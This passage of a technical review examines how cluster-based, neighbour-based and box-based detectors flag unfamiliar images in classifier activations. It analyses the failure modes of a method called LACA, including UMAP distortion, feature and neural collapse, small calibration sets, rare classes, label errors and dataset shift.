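A large value suggests an unfamiliar image. The table shows the average percentage of unfamiliar images that passed when the threshold let 95% of familiar ones through, so lower is better.

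| Familiar images and training | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 58 | 38 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive with labels | – | 17 | 11 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 67 | 87 | 55 |
| ImageNet, contrastive with labels | – | 63 | 38 |

The neighbour method's lead over softmax confidence on the ordinary ImageNet network came from one collection, close-up pictures of textures, where it let through 11% of the pictures and softmax let through 68%. On the other three collections, it let through 69% on average, compared with 67% for softmax. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance on contrastive networks may be somewhat unfair, because Sun and colleagues describe SSD as fitting one cluster per class, whereas Sehwag and colleagues got their best results on such networks with a single cluster.

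Scaling the vectors was essential. Without it, the pass rate on the contrastive ImageNet network was 61 percentage points higher. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors, so the raw distance between two of these vectors can be large even when they point in similar directions. DkNN avoids this by comparing angles. LACA normalises each unit across images, but the images' vectors can still differ in length.

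The search was also fast. On ImageNet, it took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the classification itself, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence alone. Searching only a random 1% of the training images cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds and left detection practically unchanged. DkNN is slow largely because it searches the very long vectors of early layers, so a method that needs only a late layer has much less reason to replace the search with clusters.

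### Boxes around the clusters

Clusters have a clearer purpose in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019). For each class, the method uses k-means to cluster the late-layer activations of correctly classified training images, adding clusters until the fit stops improving by more than a set amount. It then stores the smallest and largest value of every unit in each cluster. These ranges form a box, and the method rejects a new image if its activations lie outside every box of the predicted class.

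Clustering matters for boxes because a box around a whole class can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose some images of a class have activations near (1, 9) and the others near (9, 1). One box around all of them would also accept (9, 9), where no training image lies, but two small boxes, one around each group, would not. Henzinger and colleagues report that clustering can improve precision substantially.

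Smaller clusters also cause more false alarms. If no values tie, a new value from the same source falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with a probability of

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 40 units and 2,000 images in a cluster, an ordinary image of that cluster breaks 0.04 bounds on average, so the cluster's box rejects at most 4% of such images. With 200 images, the average is 0.40. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. In one test on digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms.

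Henzinger and colleagues tested detection by training networks on some classes of a dataset and treating the others as unfamiliar. When they checked several layers, they accepted an image only if it passed at every layer. For networks trained on only a few of the ten digits, combining the last three hidden layers worked better than using any one of them. For networks trained on many digits, the last layer was nearly enough. Checking 10,000 digits at four layers took about 2 seconds. They also tried combining the boxes with a softmax threshold and found no combination that was better overall.

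A yes or no can't rank the rejected images. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the broken bounds instead:

$$s(x) = \min_{h}\,\left|\{i : \phi_i(x) \notin [L_{h,i},\,U_{h,i}]\}\right|$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th monitored value, $L_{h,i}$ and $U_{h,i}$ are its bounds in cluster $h$, and the minimum covers the clusters of the predicted class. An image that breaks 3 bounds of one cluster and 40 of another scores 3.

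The monitored values come from several convolutional layers and the layer before the output. For each filter, the method records the smallest value, the largest value and the share of positions where the value is positive, so a layer with 64 filters needs only 192 numbers, whatever the image size. Only the shares of positive positions determine the clusters, while the boxes use all the values. LACA also clusters a compressed version of the activations, but it doesn't use the fuller version to check how well an image fits.

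Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their method on OpenOOD, a benchmark that many detection methods share, and reported strong results across several data sets and architectures. The older studies, by contrast, chose their own networks, training and unfamiliar images, so their scores from 2017 to 2022 show how the methods developed but not which one is best today.

### What each method keeps

| Method | What it stores | Keeps distance? | Uses class frequencies? | Layers |
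|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Centre and spread of each cluster | Yes | No | One |
| Softmax centres | A centre and a threshold per class | Yes, in the output only | No | Output |
| Mandelbaum and Weinshall | Training vectors and labels, or 5% of them | Only relative distances | Yes, among neighbours | One |
| Sun and colleagues | Training vectors, or 1% of them | Yes | No | One |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Two bounds per unit and cluster | No, only inside or outside | No | One or several |
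| Yahiaoui and colleagues | Two bounds per monitored value and cluster | Partly, as a count of broken bounds | No | Several |
| LACA | Projection models, cluster centres and class shares | No | Yes | Several |

On large problems, the methods need very different amounts of storage. At an ImageNet layer with 2,048 units, storing all 1.2 million training vectors takes about 2.5 billion numbers, and storing a 1% sample takes about 25 million. Three boxes for each of the 1,000 classes take about 12 million, and SSD's single cluster takes about 4 million. Everything except the full set of vectors would fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory, so storage alone is a poor reason to prefer class records.

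No published test appears to compare LACA with any of these alternatives on the same network and data. A rough comparison is possible with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. On this pair, Sun and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.955 for distance to the $k$-th neighbour and 0.913 for softmax confidence. DkNN's mean credibility scores in Lehmann's experiments suggest an AUROC of about 0.77, and LACA separated the mean scores for familiar and unfamiliar images about as well as DkNN did. Both networks classified 92% to 94% of ordinary test images correctly, but they differ in design and training, which can greatly affect detection.

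Results from newer methods that use several layers also suggest that keeping some measure of distance helps. Cluster paths, which keeps one, detected unfamiliar images very well, while MACS, which relies on class records as LACA does, improved little on softmax confidence. But the tests also used different networks and data, so they don't isolate the effect of distance. A better test would keep LACA's layers and clusters and replace only the class shares with the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

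## When do the clusters mislead?

LACA finds an image's cluster at each layer and then treats the image like the training images in that cluster. This goes wrong when an unfamiliar image falls into a cluster without resembling any of the training images in it.

The mean scores Lehmann reports show that this is common. On his CIFAR-10 network, house numbers had a mean score of 0.565 at $t = 0.01$. No score can exceed 1, so at least 56% of them scored above 0, meaning their clusters had a class in common at all six layers. At $t = 0.05$, the mean was 0.453, so the same was true of at least 45%. The means don't show why. The house numbers may have been far from the training images in their clusters, UMAP may have moved them closer, or the network may have given them nearly the same activations as ordinary photographs.

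### Every input gets a cluster

K-means assigns a point to the nearest centre, however far away that is. Suppose two centres lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and every training image is within 2 units of one of them. A new point at (4, 100) is 100.08 units from the first centre and 100.18 from the second, so it joins the first cluster. If 95% of the training images in that cluster are sevens, LACA looks up the same record for this point as for one at (0, 1).

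The obvious remedy is a distance limit. For each cluster $h$ with centre $\mu_h$, one stores a radius $r_h$ that contains 95% of the cluster's ordinary images, and rejects a new point $z$ if

$$\lVert z - \mu_h \rVert > r_h$$

With a radius of 2, the point at (4, 100) fails by a wide margin. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used this kind of radius to compare the widths of their clusters.

Checking every layer increases false alarms. If each layer's limit rejects 5% of ordinary images and the layers are independent, four layers together reject 19% and eleven reject 43%. To guarantee a total of no more than 5%, each of eleven layers could reject only about 0.45%. A limit that strict needs at least 219 held-out images per cluster, but Lehmann's 750 calibration images give only about 75 for each of ten clusters.

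It would be more economical to combine the layers before setting a limit. One can divide the image's distance at each layer by the radius of its cluster and keep only the largest ratio:

$$D(x) = \max_l \frac{\lVert z_l - \mu_{h_l(x)} \rVert}{r_{h_l(x)}}$$

The radii can come from the training images. Setting a single limit on $D$ with a false-alarm rate of 5% then requires as few as 19 held-out images, although a few hundred would make the rate more reliable.

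### Where UMAP puts unfamiliar points

LACA measures the distance to each centre on the UMAP map, so a limit on that distance works only if unfamiliar images are still far from the centres on the map. There is little reason to expect this, because UMAP scales a point's connections to its nearest training points so that their strengths add up to a fixed total, $\log_2 15$ (about 3.9) for 15 neighbours. A point whose neighbours are all about 100 units away therefore gets the same total as a point whose neighbours are 1 unit away.

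*FloDR* (2026) introduces another mapping method and describes an optional step of the same type. The step finds a new point's 15 nearest training points, keeps them fixed on the map, and moves the new point towards them in 200 small increments. The original distances determine which 15 points are used but not how strongly they attract the new point.

The umap-learn tutorial *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* fits UMAP to the pixels of 26,995 MNIST digits, with every 2 removed, and then adds 30,000 new digits, including 2s. The new digits from the other nine classes land where they should, but many of the 2s land on top of other digits, and some are scattered between the clusters. Parametric UMAP, which would let LACA skip the neighbour search, has a similar problem. The tutorial offers only a visual comparison, so it is unclear what share of the 2s a distance limit would catch.

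The tutorial's solution is to train the parametric version further on data that include 2s, while keeping 1% of the old training points near their previous positions. The 2s then form their own cluster. This helps once someone has noticed a new kind of input and collected examples, but it can't alert anyone to that input in the first place.

Outliers can end up inside clusters even when they are part of the data used to fit the map. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) applies UMAP to two-dimensional points that form two clusters and two outliers. The resulting map puts the outliers in the clusters, even though UMAP did not have to remove any dimensions. This is probably because UMAP always connects a point to at least its nearest neighbour.

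Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove a stronger result for t-SNE, the related technique that Lehmann tried as an alternative. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, they measure an outlier by dividing the gap between it and all other points by the diameter of those other points. Their theorem, which does not cover UMAP, shows that on a t-SNE map of a large data set this ratio can't be much more than 3.3, however remote the outlier was originally. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

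#### Distance and density on the map

Distances on the map between familiar images are also unreliable, which affects how LACA chooses its clusters. Adding the same number to every squared distance in the layer does not change t-SNE's result. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 2 units apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.69 and the silhouette to 0.0015, but t-SNE can still draw the same map. When Bergam and colleagues made a similar change to data on blood cells, UMAP moved the clusters around but still showed them clearly. A high silhouette on the map is therefore poor evidence that the clusters are well separated in the layer.

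*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports that applying UMAP to the activations of a network that decodes radio signals made the clusters more compact, but they no longer matched meaningful differences in the radio channel. The suspected cause is that UMAP split continuous regions.

Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, compared eight methods on artificial data with 768 dimensions. UMAP and t-SNE were best at keeping each point's nearest neighbours, but methods designed to preserve distances did better when all points were judged within the same fixed radius. Takaeda works for the company behind one of the other methods and argues that the usual neighbour scores favour UMAP and t-SNE. The fixed-radius test is still more relevant to LACA, because a distance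 limit also uses a fixed radius.

UMAP also assumes that the data are spread evenly over an underlying surface, so it does not preserve density well. A loose scatter of unusual images can look much like a tight group of typical ones. umap-learn's *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* describes a variant that estimates the density around each point and tries to preserve it on the map. This variant would make the map more faithful to the training data, but it is not designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

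#### Checking before the map

Measuring distance before UMAP, using the 50 numbers that PCA produces, is safer. But PCA can also miss unusual inputs, because it ignores any deviation in the directions it discards. Suppose familiar images are centred on (0, 0) and vary widely in the first direction but hardly at all in the second, and PCA keeps only the first. An input at (0, 100) then becomes 0, the centre of the familiar images.

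To catch such an input, one can turn the compressed numbers back into activations and compare them with the originals. In the example, the reconstruction is (0, 0), so the error is 100. LACA already stores the PCA directions, so this check would need almost no extra storage. *MEDAL* (2026) uses reconstruction errors in a similar way, with a neural network that maps macaque retinal cells. The errors rose for cells that did not match the reference data, whereas UMAP's transform returned only coordinates, with no sign of a mismatch.

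Another option is umap-learn's `disconnection_distance` setting, which cuts connections longer than a chosen length. Each layer would need a separately chosen cutoff.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar activations

None of these checks helps if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same activations, a problem researchers call feature collapse. A classifier only has to separate its own classes, so it can discard any information that doesn't help it do that. If colour is enough to distinguish tomatoes from cucumbers, a network may discard shape and texture, and a red ball can then produce the same late-layer activations as a tomato.

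If two inputs have identical activations at one layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, their activations are also identical at every later layer. Any detector that reads only those layers must give both inputs the same score, whether it uses clusters, neighbours or distances. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes detection from high-level layers impossible. This is strictly true only when an unfamiliar input's activations become identical to those of a familiar one. If a slight difference remains, a precise measure of distance could detect it.

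*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to look for collapse by estimating how densely the familiar activations are packed around each input's activations. If an unfamiliar input has collapsed onto a familiar one, both have the same density, so the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs must overlap. In one example, they overlapped for an ordinary network but not for one trained with additional constraints. If the densities don't overlap, collapse is ruled out for the inputs tested, but overlap doesn't prove collapse, because two points in different directions from a centre can have the same density.

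The constraints require distances between activations to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \leq L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $f$ maps an input to its activations, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The left side prevents different inputs from landing on the same point, and the right side prevents tiny changes to the input from causing large jumps in the activations.

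*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduced feature collapse. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information can also hurt performance. For example, a digit network that had to retain colour did worse on coloured digits. Because the constraints apply during training, they can't help an engineer who wants to add LACA to a finished classifier.

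In a trained network, the early layers are the best place to look for information that later layers discard. LACA uses their activations, but its layer weights usually give them little influence on the score.

Feature collapse happens without anyone intending it, but inputs optimised against a layer-based detector can also defeat it.

### When each class shrinks towards a point

Long training can also make the activations of familiar images nearly identical to one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) summarises the geometry. At the last hidden layer, the images of each class gather ever more tightly around their class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

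$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees. Full collapse requires training well past the point where the network classifies all its training images correctly, but the trend often appears earlier.

In neural collapse, a network maps familiar images of the same class to nearly the same point, whereas feature collapse can merge any distinct inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two. A network that has undergone neural collapse no longer responds to most differences between inputs, so it may also ignore the differences that make an input unfamiliar.

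#### Why the clusters repeat the prediction

Under neural collapse, k-means with ten clusters would find exactly the ten classes, and the silhouette would be close to 1. The network would also behave much like a rule that picks the nearest class mean, as *BootOOD* (2025) notes. An input's cluster would then almost always match its predicted class, so looking up the cluster would add no information to the prediction.

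LACA's layer weights make this worse. Suppose a network has four layers with mean gaps of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 1, and the last two have collapsed. Those two layers get 2/2.4, or 83%, of the total weight, and each contributes its full weight because all calibration images of the predicted class fall into the same cluster as the new input. Any input the network classifies as a 7 scores at least 0.83, provided its two early clusters list 7 as present and contain at least one calibration 7. An ordinary 7 with early shares of 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.92, while an unfamiliar input with early shares of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.85.

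It is unclear how close Lehmann's networks came to this. He trained the MNIST network for 6 passes through the data, the SVHN network for 18 and the CIFAR-10 network for 200. LACA's gap for unfamiliar images shrank in the same order, from 0.757 to 0.401 to 0.298, but the images also became harder to classify. Computing LACA's scores for the same network at several points during training would separate the effect of longer training from that of harder images.

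#### Can tight classes help?

When classes form tight clusters, distance can become more informative even as class records become less so. Suppose ten class means lie 1 unit from their common centre and equally far from each other, as neural collapse predicts. A familiar image at one mean is 0 units from that mean and 1.49 from each of the other nine. An unfamiliar input at the common centre is 1 unit from all ten. The variance of the ten distances is 0.2 for the familiar image and 0 for the unfamiliar input. MahaVar uses this difference in variance, computed from Mahalanobis distances. LACA would put the unfamiliar input into whichever cluster happened to be nearest and give it that cluster's record.

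BootOOD also describes an advantage of collapse. When collapse occurs, the activation vectors of familiar inputs have similar lengths in every class, so a vector of unusual length is easier to notice.

Other results suggest that tighter clusters can make detection worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a training penalty that pulled images towards their class centres had this effect. Scaling the activation vectors to equal length and measuring Mahalanobis distance using several layers worked better. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse squeezes most of the variation into a few directions that separate the classes, so detectors miss some simple unfamiliar inputs. It proposes examining the remaining directions separately.

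Two papers give different accounts of a 2022 study of neural collapse and detection by Haas and colleagues. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Haas and colleagues showed that scaling the vectors causes early collapse and improves detection. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), they observed that representations close to collapse harm detection and that scaling partly offsets the harm. Scaling helps in both accounts, but it also removes differences in vector length, so the improvement doesn't show that collapse itself helps detection.

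The effect of tight classes on a detector that uses distance probably depends on where the unfamiliar inputs land. Tight classes make inputs that fall between the class means easier to spot, but distance can't help with inputs that land on the means. A detector that uses only class records is worse off in both cases, because nearly every input is assigned to a pure cluster.

### Typical images with low scores

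Clusters can also make familiar images look suspicious, because a class spread over several clusters has a lower maximum score. If its images divide evenly between two clusters at every layer, every share is 0.5, so even its most typical images can't score above 0.5 as members of that class. With $m$ equal clusters, the maximum is $1/m$. If the class splits in two only at layers that carry 40% of the weight, the maximum is 0.8.

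A cap of 0.5 is low enough to cause false alarms. On the CIFAR-10 network, ordinary images averaged 0.751 and house numbers 0.453, so an engineer might reasonably set an alarm for scores below 0.5. Suppose the class has 75 calibration images, and at every layer 39 fall into one cluster and 36 into the other. Images in the larger cluster would score 0.52 and those in the smaller one 0.48, so the alarm would flag about half of the class because one cluster has three fewer calibration images than the other.

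A split caps the score whether it reflects real variety, as with the pictures of baseballs and baseball players, or is an artefact. Artefacts can arise because UMAP can break up a cluster and k-means can divide a long one in two.

When the variety is real, the same clusters can help select training data. Lehmann used them to choose which images of healthy plants to keep in a plant photo dataset with unequal class sizes. Taking some images from each cluster of the healthy class kept every visual type in the training data. With 250 selected images, the best version of this method produced a classifier with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.947 for choosing healthy images at random and 0.934 for leaving the data unbalanced.

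The lead over random choice was small and depended on which images he took from each cluster. With 100 images, taking those nearest the cluster centres gave 0.945, random choice gave 0.937, and taking the farthest gave 0.930. Still, he treats membership in different clusters as a sign of useful variety within a class, whereas it counts as a reason for doubt in LACA's score.

One way to remove the cap is to divide each share by the largest share of the same class at that layer:

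$$\tilde q_c(h) = \frac{q_c(h)}{\max_{h'} q_c(h')}$$

If a class splits evenly between two clusters, both clusters now contribute 1. A 60/40 split gives 1 and 0.67, and a rare type that makes up 5% of a class still scores low if the other 95% share a cluster. However, at layers where a class is spread evenly over many clusters, all of them would count as fully typical, so an unfamiliar image could get the full score in any of them. A distance limit would still be needed to check whether the image belongs in its cluster.

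## When do the class records mislead?

LACA's records are counts of labelled images, so they can be wrong even when every image belongs in its cluster.

### Seventy-five images per class

With ten equally common classes, Lehmann's 750 calibration images come to about 75 per class. A share $q$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a share of 0.5, this is 0.058, so the true share could easily be 0.11 higher or lower.

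Combining several layers reduces the error somewhat. In the earlier example, a 7 scored 0.80 from shares of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. That score is uncertain by about 0.05 either way if the errors at the three layers are independent, and by about 0.07 if they all go in the same direction. Images in the same clusters share the same error, which can move the whole group across an alarm threshold.

Small shares cause more trouble. If a cluster truly receives 2% of a class, the chance that none of the 75 calibration images lands there is $0.98^{75}$, or 22%. LACA then records a share of 0, which can set the score to 0 for images of other classes too, as in the earlier example with the 7 and the 9. A class can count as present in a cluster even when its share is this small. If a cluster receives 30% of the sevens, 2% of the nines and nothing else, nines make up about 6% of it, which is above $t = 0.05$.

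Smoothing of the kind CFCP uses removes the zeros, but reducing the uncertainty requires more images. A 95% chance of finding at least one member of the 2% group requires 149 calibration images per class, and halving the standard error requires 300. In the meantime, an engineer can resample the calibration images with replacement a few hundred times, recompute the shares each time and report the range of scores. This takes little compute because the clusters stay the same.

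### Rare classes

Suppose 1% of all images belong to class $r$. A cluster $h$ receives 90% of them and 5% of all other images. By Bayes' rule, the share of the cluster that belongs to $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 0.15$$

Out of 10,000 images, 90 from class $r$ and 495 from other classes fall in the cluster. LACA's share for $r$ at this layer is still 0.90. That share also counts toward the scores of the other 495 images, because LACA takes the highest score of any shared class. If $r$ is present in their clusters at the other layers as well, an unusual image of a common class can score like a typical image of a rare one. If $r$ is a disease, a doctor might read 0.90 as the chance that the patient has it, although the chance based on this cluster alone is only 15%.

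The opposite error is also possible. In a layer with five clusters, the average cluster holds 20% of the images from other classes. Even if 90% of the images in class $r$ fell into such a cluster, they would make up only 4.3% of it. At $t = 0.05$, LACA would treat $r$ as absent from the cluster, and images of $r$ would score 0 or pass as another class.

One remedy is to compare a class's share of the cluster with its share $\pi_c$ of all training images, and count it as present if

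$$p_h(c) > \lambda\,\pi_c$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a class has to be more than half as common in the cluster as it is overall. Class $r$ would pass, since its 4.3% share of the cluster is over four times its usual 1%. Drawing the same number of calibration images from every class also helps, because a random sample of 750 would include only about seven or eight from $r$. Equal sampling doesn't distort LACA's shares, because LACA computes them within each class. The 15% is also relevant to anyone who wants to know whether the label is right.

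### Many classes

The class shares in a cluster add up to 1, so fewer than $1/t$ classes can exceed the threshold $t$. That is at most 19 classes at $t = 0.05$ and 9 at $t = 0.1$.

With ten equally common classes, each class has a share of exactly 0.1 in a perfectly mixed cluster, so none counts as present at $t = 0.1$. In practice, the shares scatter around 0.1, and small chance differences determine which classes count as present. If half of the classes exceed 0.1 in each of six mixed layers, independently of the other layers, an image's own class would count as present in all six only once in 64 times.

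This is a likely reason LACA produced no usable scores for the dog breeds of Imagewoof at $t = 0.1$. The breeds look alike, so the early clusters are probably well mixed, and LACA used eleven layers. Lehmann says only that the threshold was too high, and he leaves the scores blank instead of listing them as 0. Empty class sets could also explain the blanks, because his layer weights subtract the second-largest share from the largest among the classes above the threshold, and a cluster with an empty class set has neither. He doesn't publish the class records, so this remains a guess. On Imagenette, whose classes look less alike, ordinary images still had a mean score of 0.320 at the same threshold.

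With 1,000 classes, even $t = 0.05$ is far too high. A layer with five clusters could have at most 95 classes present, so images from the other 905 would either score 0 or pass as the wrong class. A layer would need at least 53 clusters for every class to be present in at least one. LACA's search range would give it about 1,000 clusters, but a class spread evenly over 20 average-sized clusters would still not count as present in any of them.

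The relative threshold adjusts to the number of classes. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and equally common classes, it is 0.05 for ten classes and 0.0005 for 1,000. In a cluster of 1,200 images, 0.0005 is less than one image, so the rule also needs a minimum count, such as five. That minimum requires large clusters. If 1,200 images were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, nearly every class would fall short of five and be excluded. With 1.2 million training images, a well-mixed layer should therefore have only a few clusters. With five clusters, each would hold about 240 images of every class and exclude almost none, which is appropriate because membership in such a cluster gives almost no information about an image's class.

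Keeping 75 images per class would still require a calibration set of 75,000 images. Lavi and colleagues note that methods calibrated separately for each class can become unstable or overly cautious when each class has few examples. Their method, CFCP, is designed for such data and avoids part of the problem by pooling examples from all the classes in each cluster.

### Training images look too pure

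LACA takes its class sets and layer weights from the training images, which the network has already adapted to. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this effect at the last hidden layer by dividing the spread of the images around their class means by the spread of the class means themselves. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the training images collapsed towards one point per class, but the test images did not. With more training data, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. Hui and colleagues also found preliminary signs of collapse in earlier layers, so the problem may occur there too.

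Lehmann's Imagewoof network labelled 75% of its test images correctly. He doesn't report its accuracy on the training images, but suppose it was 99%. The class record for a cluster at a late layer might then be 99% beagles, while a quarter of the new images that land in the cluster show other breeds. Those breeds are below the threshold in the record, so LACA rules out the true class of every misplaced image and may give it a high score as a beagle.

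Using training images also changes the layer weights. If the 25% is spread evenly over the nine other breeds, the late layer's gap between the two largest shares is 0.72 for new images but about 0.99 for training images. If the gaps at two earlier layers are 0.1 and 0.4, the late layer gets 66% of the weight with training images, compared with 59% with new ones.

The cluster shares avoid this optimism because they are computed from held-out calibration images, but the class sets and weights are not. Computing those from held-out images as well would fix the problem. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) similarly uses separate validation data to look for error-prone groups, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. However, if a cluster has only 75 held-out images, a 5% threshold is fewer than four images.

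An easier first step is to measure what share of images belong to their cluster's majority class, separately for the training and calibration images. With 750 calibration images, the calibration share is accurate to about three percentage points, so a difference as large as 99% versus 75% would be obvious.

### Wrong labels

The threshold $t$ protects well against scattered labelling errors. If 2% of the labels in a pure cluster are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, each of those classes gets a share of about 0.2%, which LACA ignores.

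Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Suppose 8% of the fours in the training data are labeled 9. A cluster of fours will then appear to contain 8% nines, and 9 will count as present. If the calibration labels are correct and no real nine falls in the cluster, the share for 9 is 0, and all the fours there can score 0. If the calibration set contains the same errors, the share is above 0 and the fours keep their high scores. Correcting only the calibration labels can therefore make LACA's scores worse.

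*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) searched for label errors with confident learning, which estimates how often each given label goes with each true label and flags suspicious images. Of the images it flagged in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, human reviewers confirmed 54 as errors and rejected 221, so a person should check flagged images before changing their labels. In LACA, neither UMAP nor k-means uses the labels, so a correction only requires recounting the classes in each cluster, although the network will still have learned from the wrong labels.

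Some images have no single correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes data with one label per image from data that keep the distribution of several people's answers. If 60% of people read each digit in a cluster as a 4 and 40% read it as a 9, majority labels would make the cluster look as if it contained only 4s. Counting each image as 0.6 of a 4 and 0.4 of a 9 would preserve the ambiguity.

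### Small groups with many errors

A cluster can have an excellent record and still contain a small group of images that the network usually gets wrong. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines several data sets with such groups. In one, the network had to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of each kind appeared against a matching background. In another, it had to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. In a third, it had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and most of the eights had been removed.

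Sohoni and colleagues clustered the late-layer activations of each class after reducing them with UMAP, and measured the network's accuracy in each cluster.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst actual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digit below 5 or not | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

On the first two tasks, the clusters revealed only most of the problem because they mixed the weak group with easier images. The best cluster for water birds on land contained about 91% of those images, but they made up only about 19% of the cluster.

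LACA would probably do worse at finding such groups. Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and found that it often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. They switched to a procedure that splits the data into more clusters than the number chosen by silhouette score, then discards the spurious ones. LACA uses plain k-means on all classes together. If a blond man's activations land among those of dark-haired men, LACA can give him the same high score as everyone else in that cluster.

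Finer clusters may help because the network's answer depends only on its activations. If the network treats two groups very differently, their activations must differ to some degree. Sohoni and colleagues show that a larger accuracy gap between two groups makes them easier to separate.

The same problem occurs in medicine. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays into 15 groups, using the classifier's predictions and the activations of a separate, general-purpose image model. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Grouping by recorded information such as age and sex did not reveal these low-accuracy groups. In one group of skin lesion photographs, with 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, accuracy was only 5%, so the classifier must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant.

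The remedy is to store each cluster's accuracy on held-out images next to its class shares, and to use finer clusters for this purpose. This takes a lot of data. Bissoto and colleagues had about 22,000 X-rays in their test set. If 750 images were divided into 15 groups of 50, a measured accuracy of 60% in one group would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points. A search for inaccurate groups also has to look specifically for errors. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the classifiers averaged 76.3% accuracy overall and 57.3% in the worst group, but a search based on a different criterion returned a group with 98.8% accuracy.

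### When the data change

Class records also go out of date. If some classes become more common but the images of each class look the same as before, LACA's cluster shares remain correct, because it computes them within each class. The class shares used by CFCP do change. In a cluster split equally between fours and nines, the share of nines rises to 80% if they become four times as common relative to fours. One can correct the old share $p_h(c)$ using the old and new class frequencies, $\pi_c$ and $\pi'_c$:

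$$p'_h(c) = \frac{p_h(c)\,\pi'_c/\pi_c}{\sum_j p_h(j)\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

Changes in the images themselves, such as those caused by a new camera, need a different correction. One option is to give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this requires that the probability of each label for a given input stay the same and that the old data cover the range of the new data. The second condition fails for images unlike anything in the calibration set, which are the ones a credibility score is supposed to flag.

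Recent studies of changed images have measured the calibration of softmax confidence, not cluster records. Both methods rely on calibration data that may no longer match the images being classified. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as different medical scanners or locations. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size, though this often made calibration worse on familiar images. Averaging the predictions of several models also helped, but adding texture pictures then tended to make calibration worse.

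Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method similar to DkNN, which adjusts the confidence for each image according to its distance from its nearest neighbours at several layers. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue samples, and changed little on many other tasks. The researchers found that methods designed for changed data did not necessarily beat simpler ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) has since reported lower calibration errors on simulated changes with a new method designed for changed data, but this success may not carry over to real changes.

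Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. (Nils Lehmann, the first author, is not the Lehmann who developed LACA.) Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a rule for rejecting uncertain predictions accepted nearly every prediction. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models' predictions made up for the damage. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

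They found that models pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed their activations less under these disturbances than models pretrained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. Any method based on activations could therefore miss this loss, because an image could stay in its usual cluster after the network can no longer classify it.

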